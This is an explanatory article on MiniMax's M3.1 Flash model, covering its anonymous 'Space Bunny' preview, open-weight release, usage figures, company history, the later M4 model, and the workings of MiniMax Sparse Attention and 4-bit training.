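# MiniMax M3.1 Flash: the October 2026 open-weight release

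## What did MiniMax release in October 2026?

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a large language model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. The company began selling access through its own online service on 19 October 2026 and released the model itself for download on 23 October. It takes in text, images and video and answers in text. MiniMax aims it mainly at long jobs: programming, office work across several applications, operating a computer, and computer security. *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model* (Riley, 2026) reports that it succeeds M3, which MiniMax launched in June, a few months after its shares began trading in Hong Kong. An early version of M3.1 Flash had been in heavy use since late September under the name Space Bunny, while its maker stayed anonymous.

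### Parameters, tokens and context

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn incoming text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets their values. M3.1 Flash has about 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026), and uses about 23 billion of them, or 5.4%, for any one piece of text.

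The gap between the two figures comes from a design called mixture of experts. Layers of the model contain many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that scores them for each piece of text and sends it to the few with the highest scores, while the others stay idle. The arithmetic per step is therefore close to that of a model with 23 billion parameters, although the model has far more parameters to draw on. Memory use does not shrink in the same way, because the next piece of text may need any of the experts. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed copies of models, advises users in its *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* guide to plan for keeping all the weights loaded.

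Those pieces of text are called tokens. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and a thousand tokens is roughly 750 words of English. Providers bill by the token, and the usage figures below also count tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and its own earlier answers. M3.1 Flash has a context window of 1 million tokens, which is enough to hold more than the full English text of *War and Peace*.

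A window of this size matters more for agent tasks than for chat, where few people type that much. In agent tasks, the model works through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. To fix a bug, for instance, it opens a file, proposes a change, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. A single job often takes dozens of calls to the model, as Riley notes, and each call usually includes the record of the earlier ones. If a bug fix takes forty calls averaging 50,000 tokens each, it uses two million tokens. M3.1 Flash also reasons before every answer, which adds more tokens. Developers can choose among five levels of effort, but they cannot switch the reasoning off.

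"Open weights" means that a developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Chinese headlines about M3.1 Flash used the word for "open source", which suggests more. An open-weight release may not include the training data or the means to reproduce the model, and its licence may restrict how people use the files. MiniMax wrote its own licence for M3.1 Flash.

### Space Bunny

On 23 September, a model called Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, an AI programming platform. It had a context window of 1 million tokens, had no named maker, and was free on both platforms, according to Blanco's *Space Bunny* (2026).

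OpenRouter offered its first such "stealth" preview, a model called Quasar Alpha, in April 2025. According to its announcement, *“Stealth” model* (2025), users got an unreleased model for free, and OpenRouter and the laboratory logged every prompt and answer to learn how people used it and where it fell short. The terms vary between previews. For a stealth model of August 2026, described in OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page, the anonymous provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. Blanco points out that the laboratory also gets to see how people react before it puts its name to the model. Users have no assurance about the later price or whether the model will still be available next month.

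Space Bunny processed 6.8 trillion tokens on OpenCode on 24 September, its second day, more than any other model on the platform, according to OpenCode data reported in EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026). Within three days it led the daily token rankings on both platforms, ahead of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, according to 陈's *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布* (2026). Part of its appeal was that it could turn doodles into working websites, which made good screenshots. For *AI圈杀出新顶流，神秘太空兔能用涂鸦做网站* (2026), writers at the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) drew a crude doodle of a record shop's web page, with a circle for the record, wavy lines for the description and a box marked "buy", and had a working site in under five minutes. A second doodle became a 3D shop where a visitor could pull a record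 from the shelf and play it.

No company had claimed Space Bunny by then, but testers placed it in the MiniMax family by probing its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so two models that cut the same odd strings in the same places probably share a maker. On 28 September, MiniMax opened a public test of a model named M3.1-Flash-Preview, and developers immediately connected it to Space Bunny, as the Yicai journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *MiniMax新模型上线*.

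MiniMax confirmed on 19 October that Space Bunny was its model, first with a short video of a carrot-shaped rocket taking off and then, that evening, in its launch announcement. MiniMax wrote in the announcement that Space Bunny was an early version of M3.1 Flash. The two are not identical, so September test results for Space Bunny may not hold for the model on sale since October.

### From service to download

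At launch, M3.1 Flash was available only as a service, through MiniMax's API (the interface through which other programs send requests), a subscription called M Plan, or the desktop program MiniMax Code. Customers sent their text to a model that MiniMax controlled and could change, reprice or withdraw. The company wrote that the weights would follow "later" and gave no date.

They followed four days later, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The files come to 250.1 GB, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models. From 23 October anyone with suitable hardware could do several things that no customer could do on the 19th:

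- Run the model on their own machines, so that no prompt has to leave the building. The vLLM team published ready-made commands the same day for servers with four NVIDIA or four AMD graphics processors.
- Make altered copies. Unsloth offers compressed versions, the smallest of them 129.4 GB, about half the original size.
- Train it further on their own tasks, which the vLLM team also supported from the first day.
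- Sell access to it in competition with MiniMax.
- Keep it. MiniMax can take its service offline, but it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Other companies began selling access to the model within hours. By early afternoon Beijing time on 23 October, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (MapleHill Labs, 2026) listed five sellers: MiniMax, InferenceNet, Parasail, Together and Wafer.

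Hardware support is harder to judge, because an announcement of support can mean anything from a tuned, tested setup to a promise. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the same morning, in *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026), that the model was already connected to the products of ten chip makers, eight of them Chinese, including Huawei's Ascend division, and to six inference and cloud platforms. Writing for Yicai, 刘 (2026) was more cautious in *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线三天处理超100万亿Token，今日正式开源*, reporting that MiniMax said it would work with chip makers and cloud companies on first-day support. For NVIDIA and AMD, at least, the vLLM team published instructions and speed measurements.

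### How much people used it

The usage figures that circulated in October are very large. The two largest come from MiniMax itself, and the others are counts from single platforms. *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云*, a 27 October article by the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives two of the platform counts.

| Model and place | Tokens | Period | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Bunny, everywhere | over 200 trillion | its anonymous run, from 23 September | MiniMax |
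| Space Bunny on OpenCode | 6.8 trillion | 24 September | OpenCode, reported by EconoTimes |
| Space Bunny on OpenRouter | 56.7 trillion | a run that included ten straight days in first place | 钛媒体 |
| M3.1 Flash, everywhere | over 100 trillion | first 72 hours after launch | MiniMax |
| M3.1 Flash, free version on OpenRouter | about 13.7 trillion | seven days to 25 October | OpenRouter's ranking, reported by 钛媒体 |

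The total of 200 trillion tokens looks plausible. It averages a little under 8 trillion a day over the 26 days from 23 September to 19 October, and OpenCode alone counted 6.8 trillion on the model's second day. According to 钛媒体, the 56.7 trillion on OpenRouter was a record there for an anonymous model.

The second total is much harder to check. A hundred trillion tokens in 72 hours is about 33 trillion a day, more than four times the Space Bunny average. MiniMax attributed it to "real users", which presumably excludes the company's own testing. The only related outside figure is from OpenRouter, where the free version's total for the whole week, including those 72 hours, was less than a seventh of what MiniMax reported for three days. This doesn't contradict MiniMax, because the OpenRouter figure excludes traffic through MiniMax's own API and apps, through other platforms and through the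 paid version on OpenRouter. But the only evidence for most of the 100 trillion is the company's own statement.

Much of this use was free. Space Bunny was free on OpenRouter and OpenCode, and several platforms offered M3.1 Flash free for a limited time during the 72 hours that MiniMax counted. Neither of MiniMax's totals separates paid tokens from free ones. A free model that works reasonably well will attract people who would not pay for it, so the totals are weak evidence of what customers would choose at full price. The totals also don't show how many people were involved, because they count tokens rather than requests or users, and one agent job can use millions of tokens.

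The free version of M3.1 Flash came third in the OpenRouter ranking for the period ending 25 October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 came first with 33.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, a rival Chinese company, had released that update two days before MiniMax's launch. Space Bunny had beaten an earlier DeepSeek Flash model in September, so the top of the ranking can change within a month.

### What "Flash" means

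"Flash" is a product label with no technical definition. In its launch post, MiniMax described Flash as its attempt to balance efficiency and capability, and said a "Pro" model built for the highest capability would come later. DeepSeek and Google also sell Flash models, which buyers can expect to be fast and cheap but not the company's most capable.

MiniMax would like the "Flash" label to mean more than a budget option. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), a promotional text carried by the Chinese business site 财经网 on launch day, argues that Flash models are moving into the main role on complex tasks. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Businesses pay for finished work, so a low price per token helps only if the model also avoids retries, rework and the need for a person to take over. Tests are needed to show whether M3.1 Flash does so.

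Despite the "Flash" label, the model is as large as its predecessor. It has 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and MiniMax gives the same figures for M3. Several headlines on 23 October led with the 428 billion, which a reader could easily mistake for an increase. MiniMax attributes the extra speed to "more aggressive sparsity". This sparsity is in the attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the text before it. The share of parameters active for each token is still 5.4%. In M3, the first three layers compared each token with all of the earlier text, while the other layers looked only at a selected part of it. In M3.1 Flash, 凤凰网科技 reported, the first three layers are selective too.

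## Where does M3.1 Flash fit in MiniMax's line of models?

M3.1 Flash is a faster and cheaper revision of M3, which came out in June 2026. MiniMax's founder has since called M3 "very bad". MiniMax released M3.1 Flash while building a much larger model, M4, which came out in early December.

### The company

MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and its founder, Yan Junjie (闫俊杰), is chief executive. The company started in 2021, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and makes text, video, speech and music models. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued it for copyright infringement in September 2025, and the case is ongoing.

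MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026 despite the lawsuit. The shares rose 109% on the first day, to HK$345, which implies an issue price of about HK$165. In February they closed at HK$680 after MiniMax released its M2.5 model.

On the company's second-quarter results call, Yan described its strategy as "extreme value for money", according to 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was US$117 million, more than in all of 2025. 财新网 also reported annual recurring revenue of US$800 million in August. Companies usually calculate that figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, which would put revenue for the month at about $67 million, compared with an average of just under $20 million a month from January to June. That is very fast growth, but the annual figure extrapolates from one month and leaves out costs.

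### From M1 to M3

The figures for M1 and M2 in this table come from the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and those for M2.5 and M2.7 come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI.

| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | June 2025 | about 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 1 million | published |
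| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | about 200,000 | published |
| M2.1 | December 2025 | as M2 | as M2 | about 200,000 | published |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | about 200,000 | at launch |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | about 200,000 | published |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 1 million | 7 June 2026 |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 1 million | 23 October 2026 |
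| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1 million | promised, not yet out |

The models' size and context window have both gone down as well as up. Both changes are closely related to how the models handle attention. Full attention compares each token with all of the earlier text, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. M1 avoided most of that computation with a hybrid design built around "Lightning Attention", an approximation that requires less compute.

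MiniMax gave this up in M2 and went back to full attention. Kili Technology, a company that prepares training data, quotes MiniMax as explaining that the software for sparse attention was immature and that efficient attention had "some way to go" before it could clearly beat full attention. M2 also had half of M1's total parameters and about a fifth of its active ones. MiniMax reorganised the training around long programming jobs and agent tasks.

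M2, the smaller model, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. That was a new high for open-weight models, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57 and Kimi K2 scored 50, while GPT-5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 69. But M2 used 120 million tokens to complete the tests, tying Grok 4 for the most.

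The next three models kept M2's size, and the improvements came from training. M2.1 was better at programming in several languages and at using tools. For M2.5, MiniMax relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The company set up hundreds of thousands of environments for the model to practice in. MiniMax reported that M2.5 finished SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, 37% faster than M2.1.

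MiniMax had M2.7 do part of its own development work. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, researchers define an experiment, and the model then reads the logs, works out why a measurement moved, fixes code and adjusts settings. MiniMax estimated that this system handled 30 to 50% of the daily work on its reinforcement learning runs. In a separate experiment, M2.7 spent 100 rounds modifying the program it uses for coding tasks, and its scores on MiniMax's in-house tests rose by 30%. Raschka points out that both numbers are internal measurements.

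M3 returned to a context window of 1 million tokens and to sparse attention, in a new form called MiniMax Sparse Attention. MiniMax wrote in the launch post that M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at that length. M3 was also the first model in the series trained on images and video together with text from the start, and it could operate a desktop computer.

The launch post presented M3 as a frontier model. In one example, MiniMax gave M3 a broken skeleton of a program for multiplying matrices on an NVIDIA chip and let it run unattended for about 24 hours. M3 submitted 147 versions. The first used 7.6% of the chip's peak capacity, and the best, the 145th, used 71.3%. Most of the other models MiniMax tried stopped making progress within 30 submissions.

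M3 did much worse on harder tests by an outside firm. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported in December that M3 scored 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and less than 1% on a version with scientific tasks. The launch examples were real, but MiniMax chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often M3 would finish a job that someone else picked.

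### The accusation about Claude

In February 2026, the month MiniMax released M2.5, the American company Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of training models on answers they had collected from its model, Claude.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it is common when a company owns both models. MiniMax trained 28 specialist models for M4 and used distillation to combine their skills in one model. Anthropic objected to competitors distilling Claude because its terms forbid customers to use Claude's outputs to build rival models. A competitor that distilled Claude could gain some of its skill at programming and tool use without paying for all the research behind it.

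The accusation came about four months before M3 and eight before M3.1 Flash, so it is not direct evidence about how MiniMax trained either of them. The published weights of M3.1 Flash cannot settle the question either, because nobody can extract a list of training documents from them.

### Four months without a text model

MiniMax released no new text model for more than four months after M3, though it released a video model at the end of July. That month, Yan told staff that he would stop taking a salary and would put up 4% of the shares for staff incentives and another 1% to support open-source development.

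At MiniMax's partner day on 6 December, Yan Junjie said the problem had been that only one department was working on language models when the company built M3. "We are first of all a large-model company," he said, so the whole company should have been working on them. According to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026), everyone at MiniMax then spent five months working towards the single goal of better language models. Over the past year, the company had also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure, including its computing clusters and storage.

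M3.1 Flash came out of those five months, but its design was only a modest change from M3's. MiniMax kept the model the same size and made it cheaper to run, partly through lower-precision arithmetic and finer control of the chips' power use, as 凤凰网科技 reported in October. The price cut fitted Yan's strategy, but MiniMax also faced competition. On launch day, 财新网 reported on a new DeepSeek model that DeepSeek called the best value for money.

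On 20 October, the day after the launch, MiniMax's shares rose and then fell to as low as HK$168.30. 财新网 reported that this was the lowest price since the listing. It was about a quarter of February's price of HK$680 and just above the issue price. Most of the fall since February happened before M3.1 Flash was released, so the record low is poor evidence of what investors thought of the model.

The shares then fell further. On 3 December they jumped by more than 19%, to HK$132.60 (刘, 2026, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*), so they had been at about HK$111 the day before. MiniMax announced M4 that evening, after the market had closed.

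### Access first, weights later

MiniMax launched both M3 and M3.1 Flash as paid services and published their weights within a week. In its M3 post, MiniMax promised the weights within ten days. They appeared on Hugging Face on 7 June, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* page, at most six days after launch. The M3.1 Flash weights came out four days after that model's launch.

MiniMax handled M2.5 differently. The model's Hugging Face page dates from launch day, according to SemiAnalysis, and the licence file is dated the next day.

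Delaying the weights by a few days gives MiniMax a short period as the only seller. The 100 trillion tokens that it reported for M3.1 Flash's first 72 hours all fall in that period, before anyone else could download the model and offer it for less. The delay does customers little harm, provided that the weights do arrive. Those who need to keep data in-house have to wait, and those who build on the service in the meantime are relying on MiniMax's promise to release the weights, which it kept both times.

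### M4 and the missing Pro

MiniMax promised a "Pro" model when it launched M3.1 Flash. It had been planning one since at least August, when it said it expected a future M3 Pro to have about 3 trillion parameters.

MiniMax released M4 in December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. That is more than six times as many parameters as M3.1 Flash has in total, and nearly three times as many as it uses per token. MiniMax introduced M4 as "the most intelligent model we have ever trained" but did not sell it under the Pro name. That month, the language model menu on the company's website listed M4, M3.1 Flash and M3, but no Pro model.

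M4 is probably the model MiniMax had been calling Pro. It is close to the size announced in August and fills the role described in October. Yan has said design work on M4 began a year ago, so it was already under way when the company was talking about M3 Pro. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a separate Pro version of M3.1 could still appear.

Like M3.1 Flash, M4 uses sparse attention in every attention layer. It has 68 of these layers and uses a newer version of sparse attention called MSA2. MSA2 cuts the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, to a quarter of its previous size per token. A companion system moves most of the remaining cache from the chip's fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax said it did this because fast memory is scarce in China, and the shortage had been one of the main limits on its research.

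The company says the design lets M4 run well on Chinese chips. At an output speed of 100 tokens a second for each user, M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT delivered three times the throughput of the rival model Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300. The Huawei chip has about an eighth of the computing power. The result supports the claim that M4 is economical to serve, but because both the model and the chip differ, it can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

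Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page gives M4 a score of 47 on version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. M3 has 19 in the same comparison, as IT之家 reported. M2's score of 61 in 2025 isn't comparable with these because the index then averaged tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, while the current version consists of nine different and mostly harder evaluations.

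M4 is slower and wordier than most models in its price class. It took 16.9 minutes per test task, compared with a median of 12.9, and wrote about twice the median number of tokens. A task cost $1.74 on average, just under half what Kimi K3.1 Pro cost for the same score.

M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, about five times as much as M3.1 Flash. Yan acknowledged on 6 December that some users had complained about the price. He said that an improved harness, the program that manages a model's tools and inputs, would lower the cost of using M4, and that MiniMax would soon release the harness as open source.

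Artificial Analysis lists M4 as proprietary, which is accurate for now because nobody outside MiniMax can download it. MiniMax plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Its promise for M3 was firmer, with a ten-day deadline and no conditions. Until MiniMax releases M4's weights, M3.1 Flash is the newest of its language models that anyone can run on their own hardware.

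MiniMax is already working on M4.1. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, said on 5 December that he would promise only a smaller gap with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, not a better model. Yan called M4 very probably the best model in China, but said that by the company's own standards it might deserve 50 points out of 100.

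## How does the model work, and what changed from M3?

M3.1 Flash keeps almost all of M3's design. Both are transformers, the standard type of language model, in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. M3.1 Flash does less computation than M3 on long texts, stores most of its numbers in 4 bits each, and comes with a small draft model that speeds up text generation. Most of the public documentation describes M3, so some details given here about M3.1 Flash are inferred from M3.

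### The path of one token

The model looks up each text token's vector in a table. A separate 32-layer vision network turns images into vectors of the same kind, which join the text vectors in one sequence. Every vector then passes through 60 layers, according to NVIDIA's documentation for M3.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. Both parts add their results to each token's vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token, which then goes through the same layers.

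In the first three layers, the feed-forward part is one ordinary network that processes every token. The other 57 layers use a mixture of experts. Each has 128 routed experts and a shared expert, as the component list in *MiniMax-M3 — NVFP4*, a compressed copy of M3 on Hugging Face, shows. The router picks a few of the routed experts for each token, while the shared expert runs every time, so the routed experts don't each have to learn what all tokens need. The output is a weighted sum:

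$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *E* is an expert and *g* is the weight the router gives that expert. The router also stores a correction for each expert. In other models with this component, the correction makes underused experts more likely to be chosen during training. Without it, a router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest poorly trained.

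The number of routed experts per token, *k*, is probably four, as in the smaller model on which MiniMax tested its attention method. This fits the parameter counts, since four of 128 experts come to about 13 billion of the 428 billion parameters, which leaves about 10 billion of the 23 billion active ones for attention, the shared experts and everything else. Eight experts would come to nearly 27 billion, more than the active total.

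### Why full attention gets expensive

For attention, each layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far. A large product marks an earlier token as relevant, and that token's value then counts for more in the result:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

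The output *o* for the token at position *t* is a weighted average of the values *v*. The fraction, known as softmax, turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the products from growing with *d*.

The token at position *t* needs *t* comparisons, so a text of *N* tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + *N*, or *N*(*N* + 1)/2. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work, from 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens to 2,001,000 for 2,000. A million tokens need about 500 billion comparisons, and each of the 64 attention heads in every layer of M3 makes its own set.

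M3 has 64 attention heads in four groups of 16, and each group shares one set of keys and values. This design, called grouped-query attention, makes the KV cache one-sixteenth the size it would be if every head had its own set. The number of comparisons stays the same because each head still has its own queries.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) puts a cheap search in front of the expensive calculation. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, set out the method, which works as follows for each new token:

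1. The layer treats the KV cache as blocks of 128 consecutive tokens.
2. A small component, the indexer, estimates how relevant each earlier token is. It has one query of its own for each of the four groups of heads, and a single key per token that all four share.
3. Each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token.
4. Each group keeps the 16 blocks with the highest scores. One of the 16 is always the block that contains the current token.
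5. The heads run ordinary attention, with the formula above, on the tokens in those blocks. There are at most 2,048 of them, however long the text is.

Attention is exact within the selected blocks, so the only approximation comes from choosing which blocks to include. If the indexer skips a block for a group of heads, that group can't attend to it in that layer, though another group or a later layer may still select it.

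Because step 3 uses the highest score, one relevant token is enough to keep a block. MoBA, an earlier method, scores a block by the average of its keys, so it can miss a single name or number among 127 irrelevant tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention selects individual tokens and gives all heads the same selection. MSA gives up token-level precision for more regular memory reads, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Chips fetch 128 neighbouring tokens much faster than 128 scattered ones.

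A tiny change in one of the indexer's scores usually leaves the same 16 blocks on top, so the indexer can't learn from the normal training signal, which depends on small changes having small effects. MiniMax instead trains it to imitate the attention heads in the group, by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the indexer's scores and the heads' average attention weights.

In early experiments with a 10-billion-parameter model, this penalty also changed the rest of the model, and scores on ordinary short tasks gradually fell. Lai and colleagues think the model was reducing the penalty by simplifying its own attention, which made it easier to imitate. They fixed this by letting the penalty update only the indexer. They also briefly train with full attention first, so the indexer isn't choosing blocks at random when it takes over.

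Lai and colleagues compared MSA's learned selection with a fixed rule that always attended to the first block and the most recent tokens, with the same 2,048-token budget. The model with the fixed rule was worse at predicting text from agent tasks throughout training. Maps of MSA's selections show why. Every group selects nearby text and the first block, but different groups select different distant blocks.

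### A worked example at 1 million tokens

The paper counts in powers of two, so its "1M" is 1,048,576 tokens, or exactly 8,192 blocks. Each group keeps 16 of them, or 0.2%. The four groups all keep the current block but can otherwise choose differently, so a layer uses at most 61 different blocks. For the last token of such a text, one layer does this much work:

| Operation | Full attention | MSA |
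|---|---|---|
| Indexer scores | none | 4,194,304 |
| Query–key comparisons | 67,108,864 | 131,072 |
| Values weighted and added | 67,108,864 | 131,072 |
| Total | 134,217,728 | 4,456,448 |

MSA does about a thirtieth of the work here. Lai and colleagues report a slightly smaller reduction, 28.4 times, because their figure is an average over every position in the text, and tokens near the start have less text to skip.

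The indexer accounts for 94% of the remaining computation, and it still scores every earlier token. MSA's computation therefore also grows with the square of the text's length, though much more slowly. The paper's formula implies that MSA can reduce computation by at most 32 times with this arrangement of heads, so longer texts would add little to the reduction. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) proposes a tree-shaped index that would avoid scoring every token.

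### From less arithmetic to less time

Doing far fewer calculations may not save a chip much time if it spends that time fetching data. This problem takes different forms in the two stages of answering a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time.

In sparse attention, each query selects up to 16 blocks, and during prefill thousands of queries may select the same one. MiniMax therefore works block by block, so that the chip doesn't have to fetch a block again for each query that selected it. It calls this approach "KV outer gather Q". The chip loads a block, gathers all the queries that selected it, computes their partial results and moves on to the next block. It then combines each query's partial results and rescales them so that the weights add up to 1. The answer is the same as if the chip had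 processed all of the query's blocks together.

With M3's 16 heads per group, the reversed order yields about 85 calculations per byte of data moved, compared with 16 for the obvious order. However, when many tokens select the same block, as nearly all do with the first block of the text, the reversed order could give one part of the chip a very large job while the others wait. The software splits such jobs into pieces of at most about 4,096 queries.

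Decoding processes only one new token at a time, so gathering queries helps much less, and speed is limited by how fast the chip can read the KV cache. By vLLM's calculation, with 8-bit numbers, full attention reads 1,024 bytes per earlier token in each layer, while MSA's indexer reads 128. MSA also reads the 2,048 tokens it selects, but these add very little in a long text, so it reads about an eighth as much as full attention.

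Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decoding at 1 million tokens on NVIDIA's H800 chip. They attribute the gap between these figures and 28.4 to overheads such as selecting blocks, gathering queries and irregular memory access. For decoding, the eightfold limit on reading probably explains most of the gap.

MiniMax advertised different speedups for M3, 9 times in prefill and 15 times in decoding. Its model card gives these relative to M2, which has a different size and shape, so they don't isolate the effect of MSA.

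### Does skipping text make the model worse?

To test quality, MiniMax trained models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. One used full attention throughout. Another used MSA from almost the beginning. A third trained with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to MSA for the remaining 400 billion. These are a few of the results, where higher is better:

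| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programs using libraries) | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| RULER-32K (finding facts in long text) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 41.1 | 45.5 | 39.7 |

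The model trained with MSA from the start scored higher than the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 scored tests in the paper's main comparison. The converted model scored higher on 14, lower on 15 and the same on one. These results support the claim that MSA reduces quality only a little at these lengths. They don't show that ignoring most of the text improves a model, because there was only one training run of each kind, and two runs of the same design can easily differ by a few points.

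The evidence is weaker for very long texts. After further training on long documents, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another long-text test, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 for full attention. Its largest loss there was 2.1 points, on finding and ranking relevant passages. Lai and colleagues list closing the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as future work.

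The paper shows that MSA is fast at 1 million tokens, but none of its quality comparisons goes beyond 128K, so it doesn't show that MSA matches full attention at 1 million. The indexer's task is also considerably harder at that length, because the 2,048 selected tokens are 0.2% of the text, compared with 1.6% at 128K.

### Three more sparse layers

M3 used MSA in 57 of its 60 layers, and M3.1 Flash uses it in all 60. At 1 million tokens, a full-attention layer requires 28.4 times as much attention computation as a sparse one. M3's three full-attention layers therefore required as much as about 85 sparse layers, more than the other 57 combined.

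The change cuts M3's total attention work by about 58% at 1 million tokens and about 43% at 128K, according to the paper's formula. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they exclude the experts, whose compute per token doesn't depend on the length of the text. The change doesn't reduce attention work on a prompt of a few hundred tokens, because all the text fits in the 16 blocks.

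The drawback is that no layer of M3.1 Flash attends to the whole text any more. If the indexers don't select a sentence in any layer, it can affect the next token only through other tokens that did attend to it. The paper's test models also used MSA in every layer, so MiniMax had evidence that this design works, at least at shorter lengths.

### Four-bit numbers

The routed experts now use 4 bits for both their weights and their activations, the intermediate results that pass through them. The shared expert is an exception, 凤凰网科技 reported. MiniMax hasn't said why, but a likely reason is that every token passes through the shared expert, so rounding errors there would affect all of them, while shrinking it would save little memory.

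The format, NVIDIA's NVFP4, has only 16 codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 16 numbers also shares an 8-bit scale that multiplies these values to fit the group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, the scale is 0.02 and the available sizes are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. A weight of 0.05 has to become 0.04 or 0.06. With the scale included, each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

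Four-bit copies of M3 already existed, including the Hugging Face one mentioned above, which kept attention in 16 bits. Their makers converted M3 after it had been trained without such coarse rounding. M3.1 Flash instead went through quantization-aware training, which Unsloth says covers attention and the routed experts.

In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded numbers while it learns, so its errors include those caused by rounding. The training program also keeps more precise copies of the weights, because most updates are too small to move a weight from one 4-bit value to the next. The program usually ignores the rounding step when calculating updates, since the output of rounding changes in jumps and gives no useful slope. Over many steps, the model settles on weights that work well after rounding. MiniMax hasn't said how much of the training ran this way.

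The stored keys and values also went from 8 bits to 4, in both the indexer and the main attention, while queries stayed at 8 bits. This shrinks the KV cache by 43.75%. Each layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, because each of four groups has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. These take 1,024 bytes in 8 bits and 576 bytes in NVFP4, the 4-bit format, which uses 512 bytes for the numbers and 64 for their scales. Over 60 layers, the total falls from 61,440 to 34,560 bytes per token.

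Those totals match vLLM's figures for the two models, which confirms that M3.1 Flash still has 60 layers and four groups. They don't include the indexer's own keys, so the full cache must be slightly larger.

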